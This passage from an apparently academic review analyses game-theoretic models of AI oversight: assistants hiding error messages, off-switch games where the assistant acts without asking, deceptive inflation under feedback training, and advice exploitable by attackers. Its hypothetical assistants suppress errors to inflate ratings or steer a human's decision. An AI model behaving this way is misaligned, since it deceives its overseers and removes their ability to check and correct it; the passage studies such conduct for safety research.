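Emmons and colleagues also ran a simulation to examine how the human's reliability and the assistant's private information interact. Each of five products has two ratings, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees one rating of every product, and the assistant sees the other rating of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, from none to four, and the human picks from the rest. She is Boltzmann-rational but considers only the ratings she can see.

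Under Proposition 7.2, the assistant should rank the products by the ratings it knows, counting each rating it doesn't know as 0.5, and hide the lowest-ranked ones. Because it knows nothing about the human's ratings, it has to treat every remaining product as equally likely to be her choice, so the best it can do is raise the average of its own ratings among those products.

For each setting, Emmons and colleagues estimated the average reward from 30,000 simulated trials. They varied β from 0.01 to 100 with two private ratings, then varied the number of private ratings from none to five. The extreme cases have exact solutions (own calculation). Here, a random human ignores her ratings, and a reliable one always picks the visible product with the highest rating she can see:

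| Products hidden | Random human, 2 private ratings | Reliable human, no private ratings | Reliable human, 2 private ratings | Reliable human, 5 private ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

These figures match the patterns Emmons and colleagues report. If the human picks almost at random, the assistant should hide four products, making the choice for her, even though it knows fewer ratings than she does. If she chooses reliably, hiding products risks removing the one she rates most highly. An assistant without private ratings should hide nothing, and the more ratings it knows, the more it gains by hiding products.

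The gains are small for a reliable human. When the assistant has two private ratings, hiding one product raises her expected reward from 1.33 to 1.35. When the assistant has all five, hiding two or three products raises it to 1.42, but if the assistant told her its ratings instead, she could pick the best product every time and earn 1.48 (own calculation).

In the simulation, a human who chooses at random gains because hiding a product removes it from her options, not because she has less information. If she could still pick hidden products at random, hiding them would make no difference to her. The result is an argument for making choices on behalf of people who choose badly, which is more controversial than giving them less information.

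### Information when several players act

In all these cases, the two players share a reward. When players' interests compete, public information can leave everyone worse off, a result Emmons and colleagues trace to Kamien and colleagues (1990).

Suppose a flood will ruin one of two farmers' fields, and neither knows which. The surviving field will yield 100 sacks of grain, and x sacks give a farmer a utility of √x. If they agree beforehand to share the harvest, each gets 50 sacks and a utility of about 7.1. If a public forecast of which field will flood comes before they agree, the farmer with the safe field refuses to share. One farmer then gets a utility of 10 and the other gets 0, so each farmer's expected utility before the forecast is only 5.

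This problem does not arise in the assistance game, because the human and the assistant share a reward. Bassan and colleagues (2003) identified a class of games in which extra information improves every equilibrium for all players, and this class includes all games with a shared reward. Lehrer and colleagues (2010) extended the analysis to other ways of predicting how players will behave. Theorem 4.7 gives a related guarantee for assistants that act repeatedly and affect what the human sees.

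#### Who holds the information

Even when two observers share a reward, "more information" needs a careful definition. Garber and colleagues use a theorem by Lehrer and colleagues to prove that one arrangement of observations is at least as good as another in every off-switch game exactly when it is at least as informative. Here, "at least as informative" means that the other arrangement can be produced by adding noise to each player's observation separately, although the players' noise may depend on a shared random draw.

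An example in Garber and colleagues shows why they need this restriction. Two numbers are each 1 or 2 at random. Running an action earns 2 if the numbers differ and loses 1 if they match. If the human sees one number and the assistant sees the other, they can earn at most 0.75 on average without talking. If the human is told only whether the numbers differ, and the assistant sees nothing, they can earn 1 on average.

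Together, the players know less in the second arrangement, because nobody knows either number. But the human now knows the one fact that matters, which neither player knew before. Combining both observations and then deleting most of the result gives her new information, so it doesn't count as adding noise to what each player sees.

### A better-informed human may have less control

In the original model, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the human knows everything the assistant knows. If she is rational, the assistant can always wait for her decision instead of acting or switching itself off. Garber and colleagues let each player see something the other doesn't. The assistant may then do better by acting without asking, as in the file-deletion example.

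One might expect the assistant to ask more often if the human knew more. A second version of that example proves otherwise. The human's operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the assistant's code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely, only the assistant can see the type of code, and not running the code is worth 0:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| System version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
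| System version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| System version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version number. Under the best policy, the assistant always waits. The human approves the code if the number starts with 2 and refuses otherwise, because running it on version 1.0 or 1.1 loses 0.75 on average. The expected reward is (3 + 3) / 6 = 1.

Now suppose she sees the full number. The best policy is for the assistant to run code A without asking and to wait only with code B. She knows she is being asked about code B, so she approves it on versions 1.1 and 2.0 and refuses it on 1.0. The expected reward rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 6 = 4/3, but she now decides in only half the cases.

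If the assistant kept waiting every time, the better-informed human would approve on versions 1.1 and 2.0 and earn 7/6, which is more than she earned when she saw one digit but less than 4/3. She would earn even more, 5/3 on average, if the assistant told her the type of code and let her decide each time (own calculation).

Whether the human would be better off with less information therefore depends on what the reward includes. If it includes everything she cares about, she should want to see the full version number. Garber and colleagues point out that a reward function may leave out some of her preferences. If it leaves out her preference for having the final say, she might prefer to see only one digit.

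Limiting what the assistant knows doesn't reliably give the human more control either. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a program written by a novice or an expert. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks the human in the first two cases and acts alone in the third. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. It then asks in one third of cases instead of two thirds, and the expected reward falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

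#### Too few messages

Garber and colleagues also describe a game in which an extra message reduces the human's control. The assistant is in one of three situations, two of which are rare and have high stakes, while the third is common. If it can't send any information, it always waits for her to decide. If it can choose between two messages, it uses them to tell her which of the rare situations it is in, and acts alone in the common one. With three messages, it can report every situation and always waits again. If the rare situations each have a probability of 5%, adding the second message reduces her share of the decisions from 100% to 10%.

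The printed numbers don't quite prove this, because with two messages the assistant could also wait in the common situation by reusing one of them, for the same expected reward of 39/4. Raising one of the common situation's payoffs by half removes the tie, so the result itself holds (own calculation).

Giving the human fewer messages to send can also make the assistant wait less often. All of these results show only that such situations can occur, and Garber and colleagues leave open whether they are common in practice.

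### A human who ignores why she was asked

In the examples above, the human draws conclusions from the fact that the assistant has asked her. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who doesn't, and who approves an action if its expected reward is positive given her own observation. Giving the assistant more information still never lowers the expected reward, but they prove in Proposition 6.3(b) that giving this human more information can.

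A change to the payoffs of the file-deletion example is enough to produce this effect (own example):

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| System version 1.0 | +2 | 0 |
| System version 1.1 | +2 | −3 |
| System version 2.0 | −5 | 0 |

If the human sees only the first digit, she approves code on versions 1.0 and 1.1, where its average value is +0.25, and refuses it on 2.0. The assistant cancels code B and asks her about code A. The expected reward is (2 + 2) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

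If she sees the full number, she refuses code on version 1.1, because its average value there is (2 − 3) / 2 = −0.5. But the assistant asks only about code A, which would have earned 2, so her refusal lowers the expected reward to 2 / 6 ≈ 0.33. An assistant that could choose what she sees would therefore hide the second digit. If she realised that the assistant asks only about code A, she would approve it on version 1.1 and lose nothing by knowing the full number.

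This kind of human may be closer to real people than a fully rational one. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which players who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps about each other. Those experiments concern games in general and didn't test whether people ignore the reasons for an assistant's question, but they still support this case more than Emmons and colleagues can support the example with the flags.

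*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyses a similar failure. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. The action is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The robot can see the damage, but the operator only knows there is a 30% chance of it. She expects the action to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot continue even if it asked her. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot goes ahead.

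If the operator understood that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged, she would stop it, and the loss would be 100 instead of 840. Tong finds that she can learn this over repeated rounds, either from the results of the robot's actions or from its questions. When a human misses the meaning of a question, teaching it to her avoids the loss without hiding anything from her.

### Advice that an attacker can also read

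An assistant that shares the human's goals may still have to consider people who don't. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) model an AI whose goal is to help a defender but which can't tell her apart from an attacker, so any advice it gives is available to both.

In one game, a treasure is in one of two places. A defender and an attacker each search one place, and they split the treasure if both find it. Without advice, each expects to get 1/2 of the treasure. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, her expected share rises to 3/4. If the attacker hears the advice too, her expected share falls back to 1/2.

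Revealing only part of the truth sometimes helps. Another game has four equally likely states. In two of them, the defender can guarantee a win if she knows the state, and in the other two, the attacker can guarantee a win if he knows it. If the AI always reveals the state, the defender wins half the time, as she would without advice. If it reveals only the states that help her, she wins 3/4 of the time. She knows less than she would under full disclosure, but the attacker also lacks the information he needs to guarantee a win.

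Mattsson and colleagues also consider games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They prove that if public advice always enables the defender to work out her best strategy, an attacker with at least as much computing power can use it to work out his own. The proof relies on the fact that knowing one player's best strategy makes the other's much easier to compute.

The defender can lose even if the AI advises her in private. In one game, the AI knows which of two equally likely states is the true one. She can guess the state or decline to guess, while the attacker chooses between two moves, L and R. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's:

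| The defender | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, a guess is too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker's best reply is R, and the defender earns 3. With the AI, she always guesses correctly, which is better for her whatever the attacker does. But the attacker knows that she has the AI and switches to L, so the defender earns only 2.

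Ignoring the advice wouldn't help her unless the attacker knew she would ignore it. The AI can't solve the problem by promising to stay silent either, because once the attacker has chosen R, the AI would gain by telling her the state. Mattsson and colleagues point out that she would get her 3 back if the AI could commit in advance to revealing nothing.

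## Whether one model can cover both interference and deception

Scott Emmons and Stuart Russell co-wrote the papers on observation interference and deceptive inflation, both of which include assistants that can hide error messages. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can keep her beliefs calibrated, while Lang and colleagues apply the word to a policy that makes an evaluator overestimate its results. Applying each account to the same hidden error makes it easier to see whether the accounts differ on the facts or only on the label.

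### One hidden error under every definition

An installation succeeds half the time, and a success leaves the log empty. After a failure, an honest assistant lets the error message through, while a hiding assistant suppresses it. Nobody minds the suppression in itself. (All figures for this case are own calculations.)

Two humans each have a hiding assistant and see an empty log:

- **The informed human** knows that her assistant hides failures. Her log is always empty, so it tells her nothing, and she gives success a probability of 0.5. This is calibrated, but an honest assistant would have left her certain of the outcome. She is one bit less informed than she could have been.
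- **The trusting human** knows that 90% of assistants are honest but not which kind she has. She gives success a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.909.

The trusting human's belief is right on average across all assistants. Out of 200 installations, 100 succeed and 10 of the failures stay hidden, so 100 of the 110 empty logs follow a success. But with her own assistant, only half of the empty logs follow a success. She is therefore far too confident whenever she uses this assistant, even though her prior meets the condition in Remark 2.5.

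Now suppose that a success has a return of 1 and a failure has a return of 0, and that each human rates a log by the return she expects:

| Assistant and human | True return J | Apparent return J_obs | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest assistant, trusting human | 0.5 | 0.455 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Hiding assistant, trusting human | 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.455 | 0.045 |
| Hiding assistant, informed human | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

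To the trusting human, hiding looks twice as good as honesty. It raises her average overestimate from 0 to 0.455, so it is deceptive inflation relative to honesty. It isn't overjustification, because the true return and her underestimation error stay the same. Training on her ratings would select hiding, but Theorem 4.5 doesn't cover this case because it concerns learned policies that are worse than the best one, and these two policies are equally good.

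The informed human overestimates failures as much as she underestimates successes, so her average rating is correct. This does not clear the assistant of deceptive inflation, because the definition also depends on how she would rate an honest assistant. In the model of Lang and colleagues, her beliefs stay the same whichever policy produced the log. If she applied her belief of 0.5 to an honest assistant's empty logs, she would rate that assistant at only 0.25, and hiding would again look twice as good. The same holds for any fixed belief above 0, however suspicious she is. Hiding stops being deceptive inflation only if she knows each assistant's policy and adjusts her beliefs to it, in which case she rates both at 0.5.

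Several other definitions depend on what the human does next. Suppose she can run the experiment from the CUDA case, which earns 1 if the package is there and −2 if it is missing. Running it is worthwhile only if she thinks the probability that the installation worked is above 2/3. The trusting human runs it every time and averages −0.5, while the informed human never runs it and earns 0. With an honest assistant, the trusting human would average 0.5.

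| Definition | Trusting human | Informed human | What the verdict turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference, action level | Yes | Yes | Whether the assistant could have shown errors without changing anything else |
| Interference, policy level | Yes | Yes | Whether another rule with the same effects would have told her more |
| Miscalibration about this assistant | Yes | No | Whether her prior fits the assistant she has |
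| Deceptive inflation | Yes | Yes if her beliefs stay fixed, no if they follow the policy | How she would rate an honest assistant |
| Intentional deception | Yes after a failure, if the assistant hides errors to make her run the experiment | No, because she stays idle | What the assistant would do if nothing could change her decision |
| Regret | 2 after a failure, −1 after a success | 0 | What she would have earned by acting on her prior beliefs |
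| Deception that benefits the speaker | Yes, if the assistant gains when she runs the experiment | No, because she stays idle | Who gains from her action |
| Harmful epistemic side effect | Yes, unless the assistant's objective covers her beliefs | Only compared with an honest assistant | The baseline for her expected reward |
| Sycophancy | No | No | Whether the log depends on her stated opinion |

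The accounts agree about what happened to the log. They differ in which further fact they depend on: the assistant's other options, the human's beliefs, her decision, or the assistant's aims. A POAG contains the assistant's options and both players' payoffs, but it doesn't separately represent mistaken beliefs or aims that the players don't share. At least three extensions could represent them.

### Giving the human a wrong prior

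The smallest change is to keep the shared reward and add the human's possibly wrong prior over the assistant's policies. An appendix by Lang and colleagues already contains the necessary update rule. The rule is the calculation behind Remark 2.5, except that her prior need not match the assistants she actually meets.

With this addition, an assistant that shares her goals can deceive her for her own good. Suppose half of the failed installations are harmless, because the machine already has an older version of CUDA that the experiment can use. Only the assistant can see which failures are harmless, and it cannot tell her. If it shows every error, she runs the experiment only after a success and averages 0.5. If it deletes the error message after harmless failures, she also runs the experiment in those cases, and her average rises to 0.75 (own example).

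A human who knows this policy reads an empty log as "safe to run" and correctly gives the new version a 2/3 chance of being installed. A human who is sure that every error reaches the log is certain that the new version is installed, and she is wrong a third of the time when the log is empty. Both humans take the same action and earn the same reward, and the assistant behaves identically in both cases, but only the second human has a false belief.

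The well-meant false belief also counts as deception under one definition but not another. It isn't deceptive inflation, because the human expects a return of 1 and gets it. It does meet the conditions in *AI Deception*, which don't require her to lose anything.

The cluster-node example also leaves open whether the human holds a false belief. Suppose again that half of the GPU/CPU choices she sees are real. If she believes the display, she is certain each time that one node has a GPU, and she is wrong half the time. If she knows the policy, her beliefs stay calibrated. Emmons and colleagues require only that she act naively, which determines how she chooses given her beliefs but not whether she knows about the disguise.

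Ward and colleagues' intention-based definition gives a different answer because they infer beliefs from actions. Even the human who knows the policy acts as she would if she had seen a real GPU node. If she had seen two CPU nodes, she would have chosen by brand and sometimes picked the other node. In those cases, she counts as believing that a GPU is available, although she would put the probability at 50%.

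A prior over policies can't represent every mistaken human. In the hidden-error case, a prior that mixes honest and hiding assistants can give any probability of success from 0.5 to 1 after an empty log, but nothing lower. A human who thinks an empty log probably means failure must be wrong about something else, such as how often installations work. The belief matrix of Lang and colleagues can represent her beliefs because it can contain any probabilities. It is therefore more general, but it doesn't show how her beliefs would change if she learned more about the assistant.

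Tong analyses another way a human can misread an assistant that shares her reward. In Tong's game, a human who decides to correct the robot either keeps her earlier belief about its proposal or updates that belief on the fact that the robot asked. The game includes simplified versions of the assistance game and the off-switch game as special cases, so it already combines several models of oversight.

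Tong's model also contains a harmful loss of information that is neither interference nor deception. In the warehouse example, the robot stays silent because it expects the operator to ignore a question. It is silent whether the shelf is sound or damaged, so her estimate of the risk is calibrated and she isn't deceived. The silence isn't interference either, because asking would lower the immediate reward. She still lacks a fact that would have led her to stop the robot. The robot can only act or ask, and the operator sees which it does, so to cover hidden errors the model would need an added action that changes what she observes.

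### Adding assistants with other goals

A wrong prior doesn't explain why an assistant would exploit the human's trust, so the model also needs assistants whose payoffs differ from hers. This makes it a signalling game rather than an assistance game. In a signalling game, a sender with private information chooses a signal, a receiver acts on it, and each has their own payoff.

Suppose that a share h of assistants want the human to run the experiment whatever happened, and hide every error. The others share her reward and are honest. She knows h, so after an empty log she puts the probability of success at 1 / (1 + h), and she runs the experiment as long as h is below 1/2. Her average payoff is then 0.5 − h. With h = 0.1, she still earns 0.4 on average, and she always runs the experiment when an assistant hides errors, because the honest assistants' empty logs are reliable (own calculation).

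If 80% of assistants had this goal, they could hide at most 5/8 of their errors before she stopped trusting empty logs and preferred to stay idle.

In both situations, the human's beliefs are right on average across all assistants. This holds generally in equilibrium in such games, because each player has correct expectations about the others' strategies. Conflicting goals therefore give an assistant a reason to mislead the human, but they don't by themselves make her beliefs wrong on average. Modelling systematic error still requires a wrong prior, and modelling one dishonest assistant requires measuring the accuracy of the human's beliefs for that assistant alone.

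Under this extension, the main positive result about interference no longer holds: the theorems can't guarantee an optimal policy without interference. Their proof relies on the human being willing to ignore extra information, and a human whose goals differ from the assistant's won't ignore it. If she sees the error message, she stays idle, which leaves the assistant worse off because it wanted her to run the experiment.

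Learning from human feedback doesn't fall clearly on one side of this distinction. Emmons and colleagues explain that a POAG can represent it if the human's only action is to choose between two records. In this description, the assistant hides errors because the learning algorithm wrongly assumes that the human saw everything. One can also describe the trained assistant as a player that wants high ratings instead of good results. Both descriptions lead to the same policy, so the assistant's behaviour alone can't establish whether it has a different goal from the human or a mistaken estimate of her goal. A model that covers both papers therefore needs to include the learner's beliefs about the human as well as the human's beliefs about the assistant.

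### Adding intention

Two assistants can have the same policy for different reasons. Suppose one copies its installation command from a template that happens to suppress errors, while the other suppresses errors so that the human will run the experiment. Both take the same actions after every history and leave the human with the same beliefs, so we can't tell them apart by their policies.

One could tell the two assistants apart by ensuring that the human runs the experiment whatever she sees, and lowering the assistant's reward by 0.01 each time it suppresses errors. The assistant that wanted to influence her would stop suppressing them, while the one that copies the template would continue, at least if it doesn't reconsider the command. To predict this difference, a model must include the assistant's payoffs or a description of how it arrives at its actions, as well as its policy.

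Lang and colleagues leave intention to a separate line of research, although their definition of deceptive inflation includes a substitute for it. They base the definition on an account by Park and colleagues, in which deception is the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than truth. The higher overestimation error stands for the false beliefs, and the higher apparent return stands for the pursuit. Training that rewards the apparent return will favour deceptive inflation whether or not the assistant intends anything, so intention may add little for a developer who wants to know what training will produce. It matters more for predicting what an assistant will do after someone blocks its usual way of hiding errors.

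### Two concepts in one framework

The best reason to keep interference and deception apart is that they call for different repairs. Telling the trusting human that her assistant hides errors corrects her false belief but can't restore the missing information. She stops running the experiment, which raises her average payoff from −0.5 to 0. Making the assistant show its errors restores the information and raises her average payoff to 0.5.

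Interference is also easier to establish than deception, because an auditor can compare two commands and check which one leaves a fuller log without knowing what anyone believes. It also covers conduct that few people would call deceptive. Emmons and colleagues give the example of an assistant that knows a door is locked and doesn't try the handle. Trying it would show the human that the door is locked, so the assistant interferes under their policy-level definition. They also argue that interference isn't always bad, whereas calling every case of it deception would condemn assistants that filter a list to help someone choose.

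However, the trusting and informed humans have the same assistant. A developer who uses separate models for them would have to decide in advance what users know about the product, which varies between users. With a single model, the developer can keep the assistant's policy fixed and vary the human's prior.

*AI Deception* comes close to such a framework because its definition of deception covers both false statements and hiding unfavourable information. But the definition's condition on beliefs doesn't separate ignorance from error. Suppose the informed human loses only 0.5 from a failed experiment, instead of 2. She now runs it at even odds, for an average payoff of 0.25. If her assistant wants her to run it and has read the installer's exit code, it knows when the installation failed, while she still puts the probability of failure at 0.5. Her belief differs from the assistant's and the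 assistant gains, so under a literal reading it has deceived her, even though she is calibrated and knows that it hides errors. If the assistant hasn't read the exit code, both put the probability at 0.5 and there is no deception.

A more promising approach is to use one game with an explicit prior over policies but keep two separate measures. The Brier score already provides both, as refinement, which reflects missing information, and miscalibration. With a hiding assistant, the informed human scores 0.25, all of it refinement, while the trusting human scores 0.417, of which 0.25 is refinement and 0.167 is miscalibration. Neither measure covers the assistant's goals or intentions, so a modeller would have to add those separately.

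The split between refinement and miscalibration also depends on which cases the modeller averages over. Across all assistants, the trusting human's score is about 0.045, and all of it is refinement, because her beliefs are calibrated for that population. If the modeller scores her separately for honest and hiding assistants and then averages, the total is the same, but 0.020 of it is miscalibration. So part of what looks like missing information across all assistants is false belief about particular ones. An auditor investigating one product should therefore score users' beliefs only on that product's logs.
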